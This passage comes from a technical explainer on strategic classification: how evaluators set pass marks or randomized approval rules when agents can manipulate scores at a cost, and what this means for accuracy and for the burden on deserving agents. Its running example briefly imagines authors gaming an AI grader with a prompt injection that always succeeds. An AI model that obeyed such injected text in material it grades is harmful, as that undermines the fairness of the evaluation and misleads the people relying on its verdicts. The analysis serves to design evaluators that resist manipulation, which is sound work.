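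| Hardt and colleagues, cost almost purely linear | about 69% |
| Hardt and colleagues, larger quadratic share | falls quickly to 50% |
| Levanon and Rosenfeld, quadratic share of 0.2 or more | about 80% |

Guessing would score 50%, so manipulation left the standard classifier little better than guessing. A method that used the right cost recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The two papers report different results for Algorithm 1 when the cost is not quite linear. Hardt and colleagues found that it outperformed the standard classifier at quadratic shares of 0.1 and 0.3, but in the repeat its advantage soon disappeared.

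Both teams computed spammers' responses from a cost function they had written themselves; no real spammer responded to any of these classifiers. The experiment therefore shows how much an evaluator gains from knowing the cost function, but not whether spammers' real costs resemble it.

### Costs with no common scale

The threshold argument works only if all agents rank submissions by cost in the same order. If the cost is the minimum of several separable costs, Jury needs one threshold for each, and a submission has to clear them all. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it for every population in time that grows only polynomially with the population's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

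The proof turns a logic puzzle into a population of agents. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each offering three conditions, and solving it means meeting at least one condition in every clause without contradiction. Every move between two different inputs costs either 1.5 or 2.5, and agents gain 2 from being accepted, so only the moves that cost 1.5 are worthwhile. Accepting any one input therefore also lets in all the agents who can reach it for 1.5, some deserving and some not. Hardt and colleagues arrange these groups so that Jury can do appreciably better than rejecting everyone only if the puzzle has a solution, which means that finding the best rule would amount to solving the puzzle.

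The problem stays hard even if Jury knows the correct label of every member of the population, and even if costs behave like distances, equal in both directions and never reduced by a detour. However, the theorem concerns rules whose accuracy is extremely close to the best possible, with a margin that shrinks as the population grows, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within, say, one percentage point. The problem doesn't arise for an evaluator with a single score and a pass mark, because the scores are already in order.

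### The same pass mark, very different costs

To set a single pass mark, the evaluator needs to know only the reach. All six cost functions tabulated earlier have a reach of 2, so the right mark is 7 for all of them, and it makes every verdict correct. The cost to deserving agents depends on the rest of the curve.

At a pass mark of 7, acceptable agents with true quality between 5 and 7 have gaps of up to 2, and those above 7 have no manipulation cost. The average cost for an acceptable agent is the total cost over gaps from 0 to 2, divided by 5, the width of the acceptable range. The last column shows the pass mark needed if acceptance became worth 2.

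| Cost function | Average cost for acceptable agents at a mark of 7 | Pass mark needed if the benefit doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Quadratic, 0.25g² | 0.13 | 7.8 |
| Linear, 0.5g | 0.20 | 9 |
| Logarithmic, 0.91 ln(1 + g) | 0.24 | 13 |
| Flat plus slope, 0.3 + 0.35g | 0.26 | 9.9 |
| Bounded, 1.5g/(1 + g) | 0.27 | None is high enough |

Under the quadratic cost, small gaps take little to close, so most deserving agents pass at low cost. Under 0.3 + 0.35g, by contrast, an agent at 6.9 incurs a cost of 0.335 to gain a tenth of a point. For any cost of the form (g/2)ⁿ, the average cost is 0.4/(n + 1). This average approaches zero when the cost stays low until just before the reach, and 0.4 when the cost is close to its maximum from the start.

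An evaluator who counts only correct verdicts would have no reason to prefer one of these curves to another, but the agents would strongly prefer some to others.

### When no pass mark works

Under a flat cost below 1, raising the pass mark achieves nothing, because every agent below it still pays and passes. The only alternative to accepting everyone is to reject everyone, and half the verdicts are wrong either way. Nor would a cleverer set of accepted scores help, since any such set is equivalent to a pass mark. (Accepting some scores only with a certain probability is a different matter.)

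At a flat cost of 1 or more, a pass mark of 5 needs no adjustment. At exactly 1, agents gain nothing by manipulating, and Hardt and colleagues assume that they don't manipulate in that case. Raising the mark to 7 would lower the share of correct verdicts to 80%, because acceptable agents between 5 and 7 would not find it worthwhile to manipulate and so would fail.

Raising the mark can also impose costs without improving accuracy. Suppose the author can restyle a paper at a cost of 0.5 per point or use a prompt injection that always works at a cost of 0.3. An evaluator who overlooks the injection would raise the mark from 5 to 7, and all submissions would still pass. But acceptable agents with quality between 5 and 7, who previously passed without manipulating, would now have to manipulate, raising the average cost for acceptable agents from zero to 0.10.

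The pass mark is also limited by the top of the scale. With a linear cost, the right pass mark is 5 plus the reach, but no score is higher than 10. Once the reach exceeds 5, which happens when a point costs less than 0.2, even a pass mark of 10 admits bad work. At 0.125 per point, the reach is 8, so a pass mark of 10 admits everything of quality 2 or more, and 70% of verdicts are correct. No other pass mark gets more verdicts right, but this one also forces the author of a paper that deserves a 9 to manipulate the evaluator to pass.

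Relabelling the scale to run from 0 to 100 would not help, because the same improvements would still cost the same. The evaluator would need a level of performance above the present 10 that is costly to fake. Doubling the benefit can create the same difficulty even if the cost is unchanged, as the mark of 13 for the logarithmic function shows.

### Who pays for the accuracy

Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the minimum cost of passing, averaged over all agents who deserve acceptance. The average includes costs that an agent would refuse to bear. With the linear cost, the social burden changes with the pass mark as follows.

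| Pass mark | Lowest quality accepted | Correct verdicts | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 80% | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 7 | 5 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 6 | 90% | 0.45 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when costs rise strictly with the improvement an agent wants to show. As the pass mark rises, accuracy climbs to a single peak and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any rule that is more accurate than the one an evaluator would use if no one manipulated it also imposes a larger burden. In the example, only pass marks between 5 and 7 are worth considering. A pass mark of 8 is as accurate as one of 6 but imposes nine times the burden.

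Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice usually lies inside that range, whereas most earlier research on strategic classification looked for the most accurate rule, which is at the top. An aid organisation using a classifier to direct help after a natural disaster cannot ask people to prove their need at great expense, but it must also avoid wasting scarce supplies on false claims. A university may drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if it improves admissions only slightly.

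Giving up a little accuracy can greatly reduce the social burden. Lowering the mark from 7 to 6.5 makes 5% of verdicts wrong and cuts the burden by 44%, because the agents with the largest gaps benefit most. Using data on credit card customers, Levanon and Rosenfeld similarly found that adding a mild penalty for social burden to the training objective reduced the burden considerably, with little or no loss of accuracy.

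Perfect verdicts at a mark of 7 also require deserving agents to be willing to manipulate. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) describes this problem in spam filtering, where the best rule may reach its full accuracy only if legitimate senders also alter their emails to get past the filter. Suppose that in the running example, authors of acceptable work never manipulate and authors of bad work do so whenever it benefits them. At a mark of 5, the evaluator wrongly accepts the 20% of submissions with true quality between 3 and 5. At a mark of 7, it wrongly rejects the 20% between 5 and 7. At a mark of 6, it makes each error on 10% of submissions. The total error rate is 20% at every mark from 5 to 7, so raising the mark within that range only replaces wrongly accepted bad work with wrongly rejected good work.

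Announcing a range could avoid this. Hikri and Rosenfeld study agents who know only that the rule is one of several and who prepare for the worst case. If the evaluator announces that the pass mark is somewhere between 5 and 7 and then uses 5, agents below 5 give up because they can't reach 7, and honest authors whose work is acceptable pass without changing anything. More cautious authors between 5 and 7 will still work to reach 7, although they would have passed anyway. The method also fails if agents work out the real mark from past decisions, which they may well do if the evaluator uses the method repeatedly.

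The burden may also fall more heavily on some groups. Milli and colleagues give the example of job applicants whose forms contain grammatical errors. Errors suggest carelessness in native speakers, but equally qualified non-native speakers make more of them for a different reason. They therefore start further from the threshold and have more to make up each time it rises. The burden can also be unequal when two groups start at the same score but each additional point is harder for one of them to gain.

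Milli and colleagues illustrate this with real data on repayment and 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a score of 58 for their best loans. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Milli and colleagues assume that each extra point costs everyone the same, in which case the difference in burden between the two groups grows as the threshold rises.

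*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues against fixed thresholds in general because they inevitably treat some similar people differently. With a mark of 7, an agent of quality 5 spends 1 and passes, while an agent of quality 4.99 spends nothing and fails.

### Is a burden the price of any screening?

A defender of the higher mark can reply that screening has to burden someone, as education burdens the more productive workers in Spence's example. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) similarly lists queues, paperwork, trips to distant offices and repeated proofs of eligibility as burdens in welfare programmes that can lead people to self-select. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, cite a 1982 argument by Nichols and Zeckhauser that such ordeals improve targeting when they weigh more heavily on the people the programme is not meant for.

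The reply is sound when the cost is a continuous function of distance and there is a single pass mark. To keep out an agent of quality 4.99, the evaluator must make the cost of passing exceed the benefit for that agent, and an agent of quality 5 then faces almost the same cost. But this fixes the cost only at the borderline. Across the curves with a reach of 2, the average cost for deserving agents ranges from almost nothing to 0.4.

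A heavier burden also does not always improve selection. Alatas and colleagues found that recipients of an aid programme in Indonesian villages were much poorer when people had to apply for it themselves than under the usual procedure. Moving the application site further away reduced the number of applicants, but it deterred rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. The researchers estimated that waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before selection improved detectably further.

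Qian and Yu construct a case in which the burden brings no benefit. An employer hires the applicants with the best credentials and also requires every applicant to submit a polished report. AI tools let every applicant produce one, at a cost just below the value of the job. The employer hires the same people it would have hired without the reports, but those people lose almost everything they gain from being hired. Because the applicants bear the cost of the reports, the employer has no reason of its own to stop asking for them.

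Screening can be accurate without burdening deserving agents. If manipulation costs the same whatever the quality gap, and that cost exceeds the benefit of passing, acceptable work passes unaltered and no one else gains by manipulating.

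## Approval probabilities instead of a single pass mark

With a single pass mark, an agent just below it can gain the whole benefit of approval by raising its score slightly. The evaluator can remove this incentive by making the probability of approval rise gradually with the score. Suppose each added point costs the agent 0.5, as in the running example, and approval is worth 1. The evaluator rejects all work that scores below 4, approves all work that scores above 6, and in between approves with a probability that rises by 0.5 per point. An agent of quality 4 could raise its score to 5 at a cost of 0.5, but its expected benefit would also rise by only 0.5, so it would gain nothing. No agent can gain by changing its score, and every agent submits its work unaltered.

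The evaluator wrongly approves 2.5% of submissions and wrongly rejects another 2.5%, so 95% of its verdicts are correct, and no agent manipulates. With a pass mark of 6, only 90% of verdicts are correct, and some deserving agents still have to manipulate. With a pass mark of 7, every verdict is correct, but deserving agents bear an average manipulation cost of 0.20.

### How steeply approval can rise

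Let q(s) be the probability that the evaluator approves work scoring s, and c(t|s) the cost of presenting work of quality s as work of quality t. With a benefit of 1, nobody has a reason to manipulate as long as

q(t) − q(s) ≤ c(t|s) for every s and t.

The approval probability q cannot rise between two scores by more than the cost of moving between them. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, call this a Lipschitz constraint, after the mathematical term for a limit on how steeply a function can change. A pass mark breaks the constraint whenever small manipulations cost little, because q jumps from 0 to 1 at the mark.

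A curve that is only slightly too steep creates only a slight temptation. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, consider rules under which the approval probabilities of two inputs never differ by more than α times the cost of moving between them, plus a constant β. They prove that manipulation at a cost of c then gains an agent at most

(α − 1)c + β.

With α = 1 and β = 0, nobody gains by manipulating the evaluator. If approval in the example rose by 0.6 per point instead of 0.5, α would be 1.2, and an agent who moved up one point would gain 0.1. Under a pass mark, an agent just below the threshold gains nearly 1 by crossing it.

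The constraint applies to every pair of scores, however close together, and this rules out graded approval for some cost functions. Under the quadratic cost of 0.25g², for example, a hundred equal steps across a gap of 2 cost only 0.01 in total. The approval probability cannot rise by more than the cost of each step, so it can rise by at most 0.01 across the gap, and smaller steps lower this limit towards zero. Only a constant approval probability would keep every agent honest. This is true even if no agent can combine several manipulations, because there are agents at every score along the way and a small step costs each of them almost nothing.

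Braverman and Garg therefore assume that a detour never costs less than the direct route, and that lowering a score is free. They measure a rule by its efficiency, which is the share of correct verdicts minus what deserving agents spend on manipulation, averaged over the whole population. Their Theorem 1 says that some rule satisfying the constraint is at least as efficient as any other rule. The proof starts from an arbitrary rule f and builds a replacement:

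1. Work out what each agent gains under f after subtracting the cost of its best manipulation. Let the new rule approve that agent's unaltered work with a probability equal to this net gain.
2. The new rule satisfies the constraint. If one agent could profit by imitating another, it could already have done better under f by copying the other agent's manipulation.
3. Deserving agents who manipulated under f may now have a lower chance of approval, but the loss is no larger than the cost they save.
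4. Undeserving agents who manipulated under f also have a lower chance of approval, which makes the verdicts more accurate.

In the running example, the curve rising from 4 to 6 is the most efficient rule, with an efficiency of 0.95. The pass mark of 7 has an efficiency of 0.90, because the deserving half of the agents spend 0.20 on average. But Braverman and Garg note that the theorem fails if a unit of the agents' spending counts for less than a unit of accuracy.

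Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, find that graded approval can be optimal when agents compete for a limited number of places. The cost is linear, as in the running example, and the planner values both good matches and the agents' own welfare. When the number of places grows in proportion to the number of applicants, the planner should randomize among applicants near the cutoff. These applicants then have no reason to inflate their signals, and those slightly above them need less inflation to stay ahead. The loss in match quality is small because applicants near the cutoff are almost equally deserving. Li and Qiu also find that, over any range of quality, the planner should either remove the incentive to inflate completely or rank applicants strictly and accept the effort they put into inflating their signals.

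### A strict standard with a few consolation approvals

Perez-Richet and Skreta give the agents' costs no weight at all. Their designer wants the approved work to be as good as possible, counting each approval as a gain or loss equal to the distance between the work's quality and the acceptable standard. Theorem 1 of their 2022 paper describes the best rule for this purpose. The designer chooses a top approval probability p and an operational standard ŝ, which is usually stricter than the quality the designer really requires. The rule then approves work

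- with probability p if it scores ŝ or more;
- with probability max{p − γc(ŝ|s), 0} if its score s is below ŝ.

Here γ scales all the costs. An agent of quality s who falsifies to ŝ gets approval with probability p at a cost of γc(ŝ|s), so its net gain is p − γc(ŝ|s). The rule gives the agent the same net gain for submitting the work unaltered. The agent also can't gain by stopping at some score t below ŝ, because its net gain would be p − γc(ŝ|t) − γc(t|s), and by the upward triangle inequality the two costs add up to at least γc(ŝ|s).

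Every agent below ŝ with a positive chance of approval is therefore indifferent between honesty and falsifying to the standard. Perez-Richet and Skreta resolve these ties in the designer's favour. Agents with acceptable work falsify to ŝ and the rule approves them with probability p, while agents with unacceptable work stay honest and get only their small chance of approval. Perez-Richet and Skreta call falsification by agents with acceptable work productive, because it raises the chance of approval for good work but not for bad work.

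A standard set well above the lowest acceptable score keeps out agents who fall just short of acceptable, while agents with good work raise their own scores to meet it. Approving all acceptable scores with probability p would seem simpler, and good agents would not have to raise their scores, but the agents just short of acceptable could then qualify with very little manipulation.

The proof compares the graded rule with an arbitrary one. Suppose the other rule's highest approval probability is p, offered at an acceptable score ŝ. That rule approves good work with probability at most p, and bad work of quality s with probability at least p − γc(ŝ|s), since the agent could always falsify to ŝ. The graded rule attains both bounds, so it does at least as well as the other rule. Only p and ŝ remain to be chosen.

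The designer can break most of the ties, so relying on them is less fragile than it may look. Lowering the approval probability for acceptable scores just below ŝ gives the agents who deserve those scores a strict reason to falsify, and they are supposed to move up anyway. A tiny bonus for unacceptable scores would likewise give the other agents a strict reason to stay honest.

Besides the upward triangle inequality, the theorem requires a continuous cost that is zero for honesty and rises strictly with distance. Perez-Richet and Skreta also assume that, for an agent exactly at the acceptable standard, imitating the best work costs at least as much as imitating the worst, unless imitating the best costs more than approval is worth. If a rival rule offers its highest approval probability for a low score, this assumption lets the designer find a high score that is equally costly to reach and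 reward that one instead.

### A pass mark of 10 and a graded rule

At 0.16 per point, the reach is 6.25, so even a pass mark of 10, the top of the scale, admits every submission with a true quality of 3.75 or higher. The evaluator therefore wrongly accepts the 12.5% of submissions between 3.75 and 5.

The graded rule also sets ŝ at 10 and p at 1. Below 10, it approves a score of s with probability 1 − 0.16(10 − s), or zero if that is negative. The probability is 0 at a score of 3.75 and 0.2 at a score of 5. Agents of quality 5 or more raise their scores to 10 and are always approved. Agents of quality between 3.75 and 5 stay honest and are approved with a probability between 0 and 0.2, averaging 0.1. The evaluator wrongly accepts 1.25% of submissions, a tenth as many as before, and wrongly rejects none.

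The improvement lasts as manipulation becomes cheaper, although it shrinks in the end.

| Cost per point | Wrong verdicts with a pass mark of 10 | Wrong verdicts with the graded rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| 0.125 | 30% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% |

When manipulation costs 0.1 per point, an agent with worthless work just breaks even by inflating its score to 10, so the pass mark can't separate good work from bad. The graded rule still gets seven verdicts in eight right, because reaching the same score costs a worse agent more, and a smaller chance of approval is therefore enough to keep it honest.

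*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) points out that the best randomized rule is never worse than the best fixed rule, since a fixed rule is a randomized rule that puts all its probability on one choice. The paper proves that randomizing is strictly better when the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and two fixed rules that agents cannot prepare for at once are tied for best. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the example at 0.16 per point, the graded rule beats the pass mark of 10 even though no other fixed rule is as good as that pass mark.

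The graded rule does not help deserving agents, who still have to reach a score of 10, at an average cost of 0.40 each, just as under the pass mark. The rule's accuracy also depends on their willingness to manipulate the evaluator. If they never did, the rule would approve their work with an average probability of 0.6 and wrongly reject 20% of all submissions. A pass mark of 10 would be far worse in that case, since it would reject practically all honest work.

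### High, middle and low costs

Perez-Richet and Skreta divide the possible costs into three ranges. The low range exists only if the average submission is below the acceptable standard. In the running example both are 5, so there is no low range. Suppose instead that the best fifth of submissions is removed, so that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 8 and averages 4. Work is still acceptable from 5 up, and lowering a score is free or nearly so.

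| Cost per point | Range | Standard ŝ | Top probability p | Unacceptable work that gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | High | 7 | 1 | None |
| 0.2 | Middle | 8 | 1 | Quality 3 to 5, with probability 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Low | 8 | 0.6 | Quality 2 to 5, with probability 0 to 0.3 |

In the high range, the scale extends far enough to include a standard that no undeserving agent wants to reach. An ordinary pass mark at ŝ then gives the same perfect verdicts, so the graded part of the rule is unnecessary. In the middle range, the scale is too short for such a standard, and the designer has to approve some unacceptable work at random to keep undeserving agents from falsifying their scores up to the top of the scale.

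In the low range, the designer also rejects some good work at random. With p = 1 and a cost of 0.1 per point, even a submitter with worthless work would need a 0.2 chance of approval to stay honest. The approved work would then fall slightly below the acceptable standard on average, and the designer would do better to reject everything. Lowering p to 0.6 rejects all work below 2. Work between 2 and 8 averages exactly 5, so cutting its approval probability by the same amount across that range does not reduce the designer's payoff. The result is worth half as much to the designer as perfect verdicts would be.

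A higher cost of falsification always helps the designer until the verdicts are perfect. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that it helps agents when the cost is in the low or high range, but hurts them in the middle range. In the original running example, agents are worst off at a cost of 0.2 per point, where the verdicts first become perfect. They average 0.25 after costs, compared with 0.5 if nobody could manipulate.

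### What a flat cost allows

Theorem 1 does not cover flat costs, which are neither continuous nor strictly rising. But the incentive constraint still applies, and it limits what any rule can achieve. This limit is derived below from the constraint, and Perez-Richet and Skreta do not state it.

1. Let F be the flat cost and p the highest approval probability that the rule offers for any score. No agent's chance of approval can exceed p.
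2. Any agent, however bad its work, can present the score that earns p and pay F. Its net gain would be p − F.
3. Whatever the agent actually does must be at least as good for it, so its net gain is at least p − F. Its chance of approval can't be lower than its net gain, so that is also at least p − F.

Every agent's chance of approval therefore lies between p − F and p, so good and bad work can differ in approval probability by at most F. This bound holds for any approval rule because its derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the approval curve.

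When half of all submissions are acceptable and manipulation has a flat cost F, at most (1 + F)/2 of the verdicts can be correct. At a cost of 0.3, the limit is 65%, compared with 50% for a pass mark. At a cost of 0.01, it is 50.5%, barely better than chance. Braverman and Garg's smallest example reaches the limit. It has two equally common types, one qualified and one not, and an imitation cost of 0.5. Their rule always approves the qualified type and approves the unqualified type half the time. Nobody manipulates, and 75% of the verdicts are correct, while no fixed rule does better than 50%.

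Different rules can reach the same limit. With F = 0.3, the evaluator could approve every score of 5 or more and 70% of the rest, or it could approve 30% of scores of 5 or more and none of the rest. Under both rules, 65% of verdicts are right and nobody has a reason to manipulate. But the first rule accepts 85% of all submissions, while the second accepts only 15%, all of them good. A journal that would rather lose good papers than publish bad ones should prefer the second.

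The limit also holds when a route with a flat cost exists alongside a more expensive one. Suppose again that authors can restyle a paper at 0.5 per point or use a prompt injection that always works and costs 0.3. Under any pass mark up to 10, all papers get in. The evaluator can do better by approving every score of 5.6 or more and approving lower scores with 70% probability. Restyling from 5 to 5.6 costs exactly 0.3, so authors with papers below 5 cannot gain by either route, while those with papers between 5 and 5.6 restyle and get in. As before, 65% of verdicts are correct. Neither more expensive restyling nor a stricter standard would raise this figure, because the injection reaches any standard for 0.3. Only a rule that responds to signs of manipulation as well as the score can escape the limit.

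### Rules that reward only a middle band, or everything outside it

Unlike the rules described so far, the best rule sometimes gives a higher score a lower chance of approval. Braverman and Garg give an example with three equally common levels of quality, where levels 2 and 3 deserve approval and level 1 does not. Level 1 can imitate level 2 for free, and both can imitate level 3 at a cost of 0.9. The best rule always approves level 3, never approves level 2, and approves level 1 with probability 0.1. Agents at level 2 imitate level 3 because they would otherwise be rejected. Agents at level 1 would gain only 0.9 by doing the same, which equals the cost, so they stay. About 97% of verdicts are correct. If a higher score never lowered the chance of approval, no rule could get more than two thirds right, because agents at level 1 would end up with the same score as agents at level 2.

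Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, study a different source of such rules. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a requirement, and compliance is a real improvement that changes the correct verdict. The designer sees only a noisy score that tends to be higher for those who comply. If compliance is all or nothing, the best rule always has a single threshold, although it may reward scores below it instead of above it.

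Penn and Patty then add cheating, which costs a fraction κ of what compliance would cost the same person and produces scores almost as good. Cheaters count as noncompliant. The best rule now has one or two thresholds. With two, it rewards either only the scores between them or only the scores outside them. The proof assumes that the score distributions share an exponential form, as normal distributions with equal spread do.

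In one of Penn and Patty's examples, cheating costs 40% as much as compliance. Scores average 0 for people who do nothing, 1.75 for cheaters and 2 for those who comply, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Penn and Patty compare the most accurate single threshold with a rule that rejects only scores between −0.04 and 1.28.

| | Single threshold at 1.11 | Reject only the middle band |
|---|---|---|
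| Correct verdicts | 61% | 62% |
| People who comply | 65% | 63% |
| People who cheat | 35% | 21% |

The two-cut rule works by making doing nothing less of a disadvantage. Under the single threshold, doing nothing brings a reward about 13% of the time and cheating about 74%. Under the two-cut rule, the figures are about 58% and 72%, so many people no longer find cheating worthwhile. The designer gets fewer misleading scores but rewards many people who did nothing.

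In another example, compliance is burdensome and few people would choose it anyway. The most accurate single threshold rewards scores below −1.5, which discourages compliance so much that the designer can assume almost everyone is noncompliant. A rule that rewards only scores between 0.85 and 1.08 raises accuracy from 87% to 88% but increases cheating from almost nothing to 18%. An accurate rule can therefore encourage the manipulation it is supposed to withstand. Penn and Patty found both two-cut rules by calculation and say they are more accurate than any single threshold, but do not claim they are the best possible.

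These results depend on the cost of cheating rising with a person's cost of compliance, much as a distance cost would. Penn and Patty note that if cheating cost everyone the same fixed amount, compliance, cheating and doing nothing could not coexist in equilibrium. The results also depend on noise, since nobody in the model can choose an exact score. This fits authors who have only rough control over the scores a grader gives them. But the model allows only those three behaviours, so it excludes deliberately producing terrible work. An author who could do that would be almost certain of approval under a rule that rejects only a middle band, so such a rule would fail where lowering a score is free, as in the running example.

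### Can an evaluator justify a lottery?

Two authors who submit equally good papers may get different verdicts under a graded rule, and the evaluator could not give either author a reason for the verdict. Braverman and Garg acknowledge that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with the same features. Wu and colleagues add that the same person may get different verdicts on different occasions.

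A defender can answer that pass marks are arbitrary too, since they give opposite verdicts on papers of almost equal quality, while a graded rule gives such papers almost the same chance. Wu and colleagues use essentially the same condition to define fairness as to limit manipulation, namely that similar inputs should have similar probabilities of approval. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Fraud-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, likewise conclude that rules immune to gaming make allocation fairer and more trusted, but somewhat less efficient. The two sides disagree about whether fairness concerns the chance an author had or the verdict the author received. A lottery is easier to defend if fairness concerns the chance, but a rejected author probably cares more about the verdict.

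Some evidence suggests that people can benefit from randomization. Li and Qiu cite a 2022 study of Turkish college admissions by Krishna and colleagues, which found that assigning places by lottery among students with lower scores makes the process less stressful for students in general. But those students were competing for scarce seats, so some had to miss out. Randomly rejecting a good essay is harder to justify when the evaluator could accept all the good ones.

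Repeated submission is a more practical difficulty. At 0.16 per point, a paper of quality 4.5 has a 12% chance of approval under the graded rule. If its author can submit it ten times with independent draws, the chance of at least one approval is 72%. The evaluator could prevent this by drawing one random pass mark for everyone and keeping it secret, so that the same paper always gets the same verdict. Wu and colleagues prove that a single random threshold preserves the smoothness of the original rule. In the example at the start of this section, this would mean drawing a mark between 4 and 6. However, the number of acceptances would vary more because one draw would decide the verdict on every borderline paper. Authors who work out the mark from early verdicts will also treat it as an ordinary pass mark.

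The evaluator also has to keep its promise to use these probabilities. Once agents submit honest work, an evaluator who can see the scores does better by approving every score of 5 or more and rejecting the rest. Agents who expect this will manipulate again. Braverman and Garg prove that the evaluator has this incentive whenever a randomized rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. They suggest using a noisier score instead, because it is easier to commit to not having precise information than to ignoring it.

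Perez-Richet and Skreta offer another way to keep the promise. In their model, the test itself randomizes and reports only "approve" or "reject". Whoever receives the report does best to follow it, so only the test's designer has to commit. An AI evaluator could work this way if it gave an editor its verdict but not the score, although the editor could not then check one against the other.

An evaluator that cannot commit to a rule in advance can use delay instead of a lottery. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a worker on probation and decides from moment to moment how hard to look for evidence of good or bad work. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a constant cost per unit of time. Imitation becomes worthwhile if the test is too informative, so to deter it the employer must keep the test within an "information budget", much as a flat cost limits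 how far approval probabilities can differ. The budget limits how fast the employer can learn, but the employer can keep learning for longer. In equilibrium, the employer either waits and then decides correctly, or decides at once and risks a mistake.

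## Setting the rule when costs are unknown or differ between agents

An evaluator rarely knows exactly what manipulation costs. In the running example, an evaluator who believes that each point costs 0.5 sets the pass mark at 7, expecting to admit exactly the work of quality 5 or more. If a point really costs 0.4, agents will raise their scores by up to 2.5 points instead of 2, so work of quality 4.5 to 5 also passes and 5% of verdicts are wrong. If a point costs 0.6, agents with work of quality between 5 and 5.33 give up and fail, and about 3% of verdicts are wrong.

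Overestimating a flat cost by the same 0.1 can cause far more wrong verdicts. Suppose the evaluator believes that manipulation costs a flat 1.05, which is more than the benefit of 1, and so leaves the pass mark at 5. If the true cost is 0.95, every agent below the mark manipulates and half of all verdicts are wrong, compared with 5% in the previous case.

Mistakes about the slope can also be serious. The damage depends on the error in the reach, which is 1 divided by the cost per point, so the same error in the cost per point does more damage when that cost is low. An evaluator who believes that a point costs 0.2 expects a reach of 5 and sets the mark at 10. If a point actually costs 0.1, the reach is 10, so everyone passes and half of the verdicts are again wrong.

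### A perfect rule for the wrong cost

The running example is also forgiving because it spreads quality evenly, so only a few submissions lie close to the standard. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that without such an assumption, any error about the cost can be disastrous. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Take two cost functions that price movement differently in at least one direction, and any number ε between 0 and ½. There is then a population for which

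- each cost function has a classifier that makes no errors when agents face that cost;
- every classifier that is perfect under the first cost misjudges a share ε of the population under the second;
- every classifier that is perfect under the second cost misjudges a share 1 − ε under the first.

(The printed theorem names the second cost twice in the last part, but the proof shows that these errors arise under the first.)

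The proof puts acceptable inputs just above the ideal boundary and unacceptable ones just below it. With a single score, for example, 10% of submissions might have a quality of 5.1 and the other 90% a quality of 4.9. At a cost of 0.5 per point, any pass mark between 6.9 and 7.1 separates the two groups. At 0.4 per point, the mark has to be between 7.4 and 7.6. An evaluator who picks 7 when the cost is 0.4 accepts all the unacceptable submissions, so 90% of verdicts are wrong. One who picks 7.5 when the cost is 0.5 rejects all the acceptable submissions, so 10% are wrong. If the two groups are closer together, even smaller differences in cost produce the same failure.

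A population that fits the evaluator's mistake so exactly would be bad luck. Theorem 3.2 covers a more ordinary case, with two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions of equal spread. For a single score, let d be the distance from each class's average to the midpoint between them, σ the standard deviation within each class, and e the evaluator's error about the reach. The mistake then raises the share of wrong verdicts by

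Φ(d/σ) − ½[Φ((d − e)/σ) + Φ((d + e)/σ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose good work averages 6, bad work averages 4 and the standard deviation is 1. Even a perfectly informed evaluator would misjudge 16% of submissions. Mistaking a cost of 0.4 for 0.5 makes e, the error in the reach, equal to 0.5 and adds about 3 percentage points. An error of 0.1 adds about 0.1 points, because a mark slightly too low accepts more bad work but also nearly as much additional good work, while an error of 2 adds 26 points.

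If whoever sets the rule thinks a flat cost is below the benefit when it is actually above it, or the reverse, the error in the reach is unlimited. As e grows, the formula approaches Φ(d/σ) − ½, which is the evaluator's entire advantage over guessing.

Rules with many inputs are more fragile, because the error in the reach depends on the inverse of the cost in each direction. A tiny error in estimating the cost of the lowest-cost direction can make the reach badly wrong, even if the other costs are estimated accurately. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld plot examples in which the added error rises towards 50% as the number of inputs grows.

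### How far agents can push a score

Suppose an AI grader adds up marks for style and evidence, with weights β₁ and β₂. A point of style costs the author c₁ and a point of evidence costs c₂, and the cost of changing both is the straight-line distance after scaling each change by its price. An author who is willing to spend 1 can then raise the total score by at most

√((β₁/c₁)² + (β₂/c₂)²).

If both weights are 1 and the cost per point is 0.25 for style and 1 for evidence, the author can add 4.1 points. Halving the weight on style cuts this to 2.2, while halving the weight on evidence lowers it only to 4.0.

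The square root is an example of a dual norm, which is the largest rise in the score that one unit of movement, as measured by the cost function, can produce. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that, in general, the most an agent can add to its score is this dual norm times the agent's reach, u*. An input contributes a lot to the dual norm if it has a large weight or is easy to change, so an evaluator can make the score harder to manipulate by reducing the weight on the inputs that are easiest to change.

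When costs are unknown, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose a minimax rule, the one whose worst error across all plausible costs is smallest. If a point costs between 0.4 and 0.6 in the running example, the minimax pass mark is about 7.08, which misjudges at most 4.2% of submissions. Assuming the lowest plausible cost can cause larger errors, because it can overestimate how far deserving agents will go to raise their scores. It leads to a mark of 7.5, and if a point really costs 0.6, that mark rejects acceptable work with quality up to 5.83, or 8.3% of all submissions.

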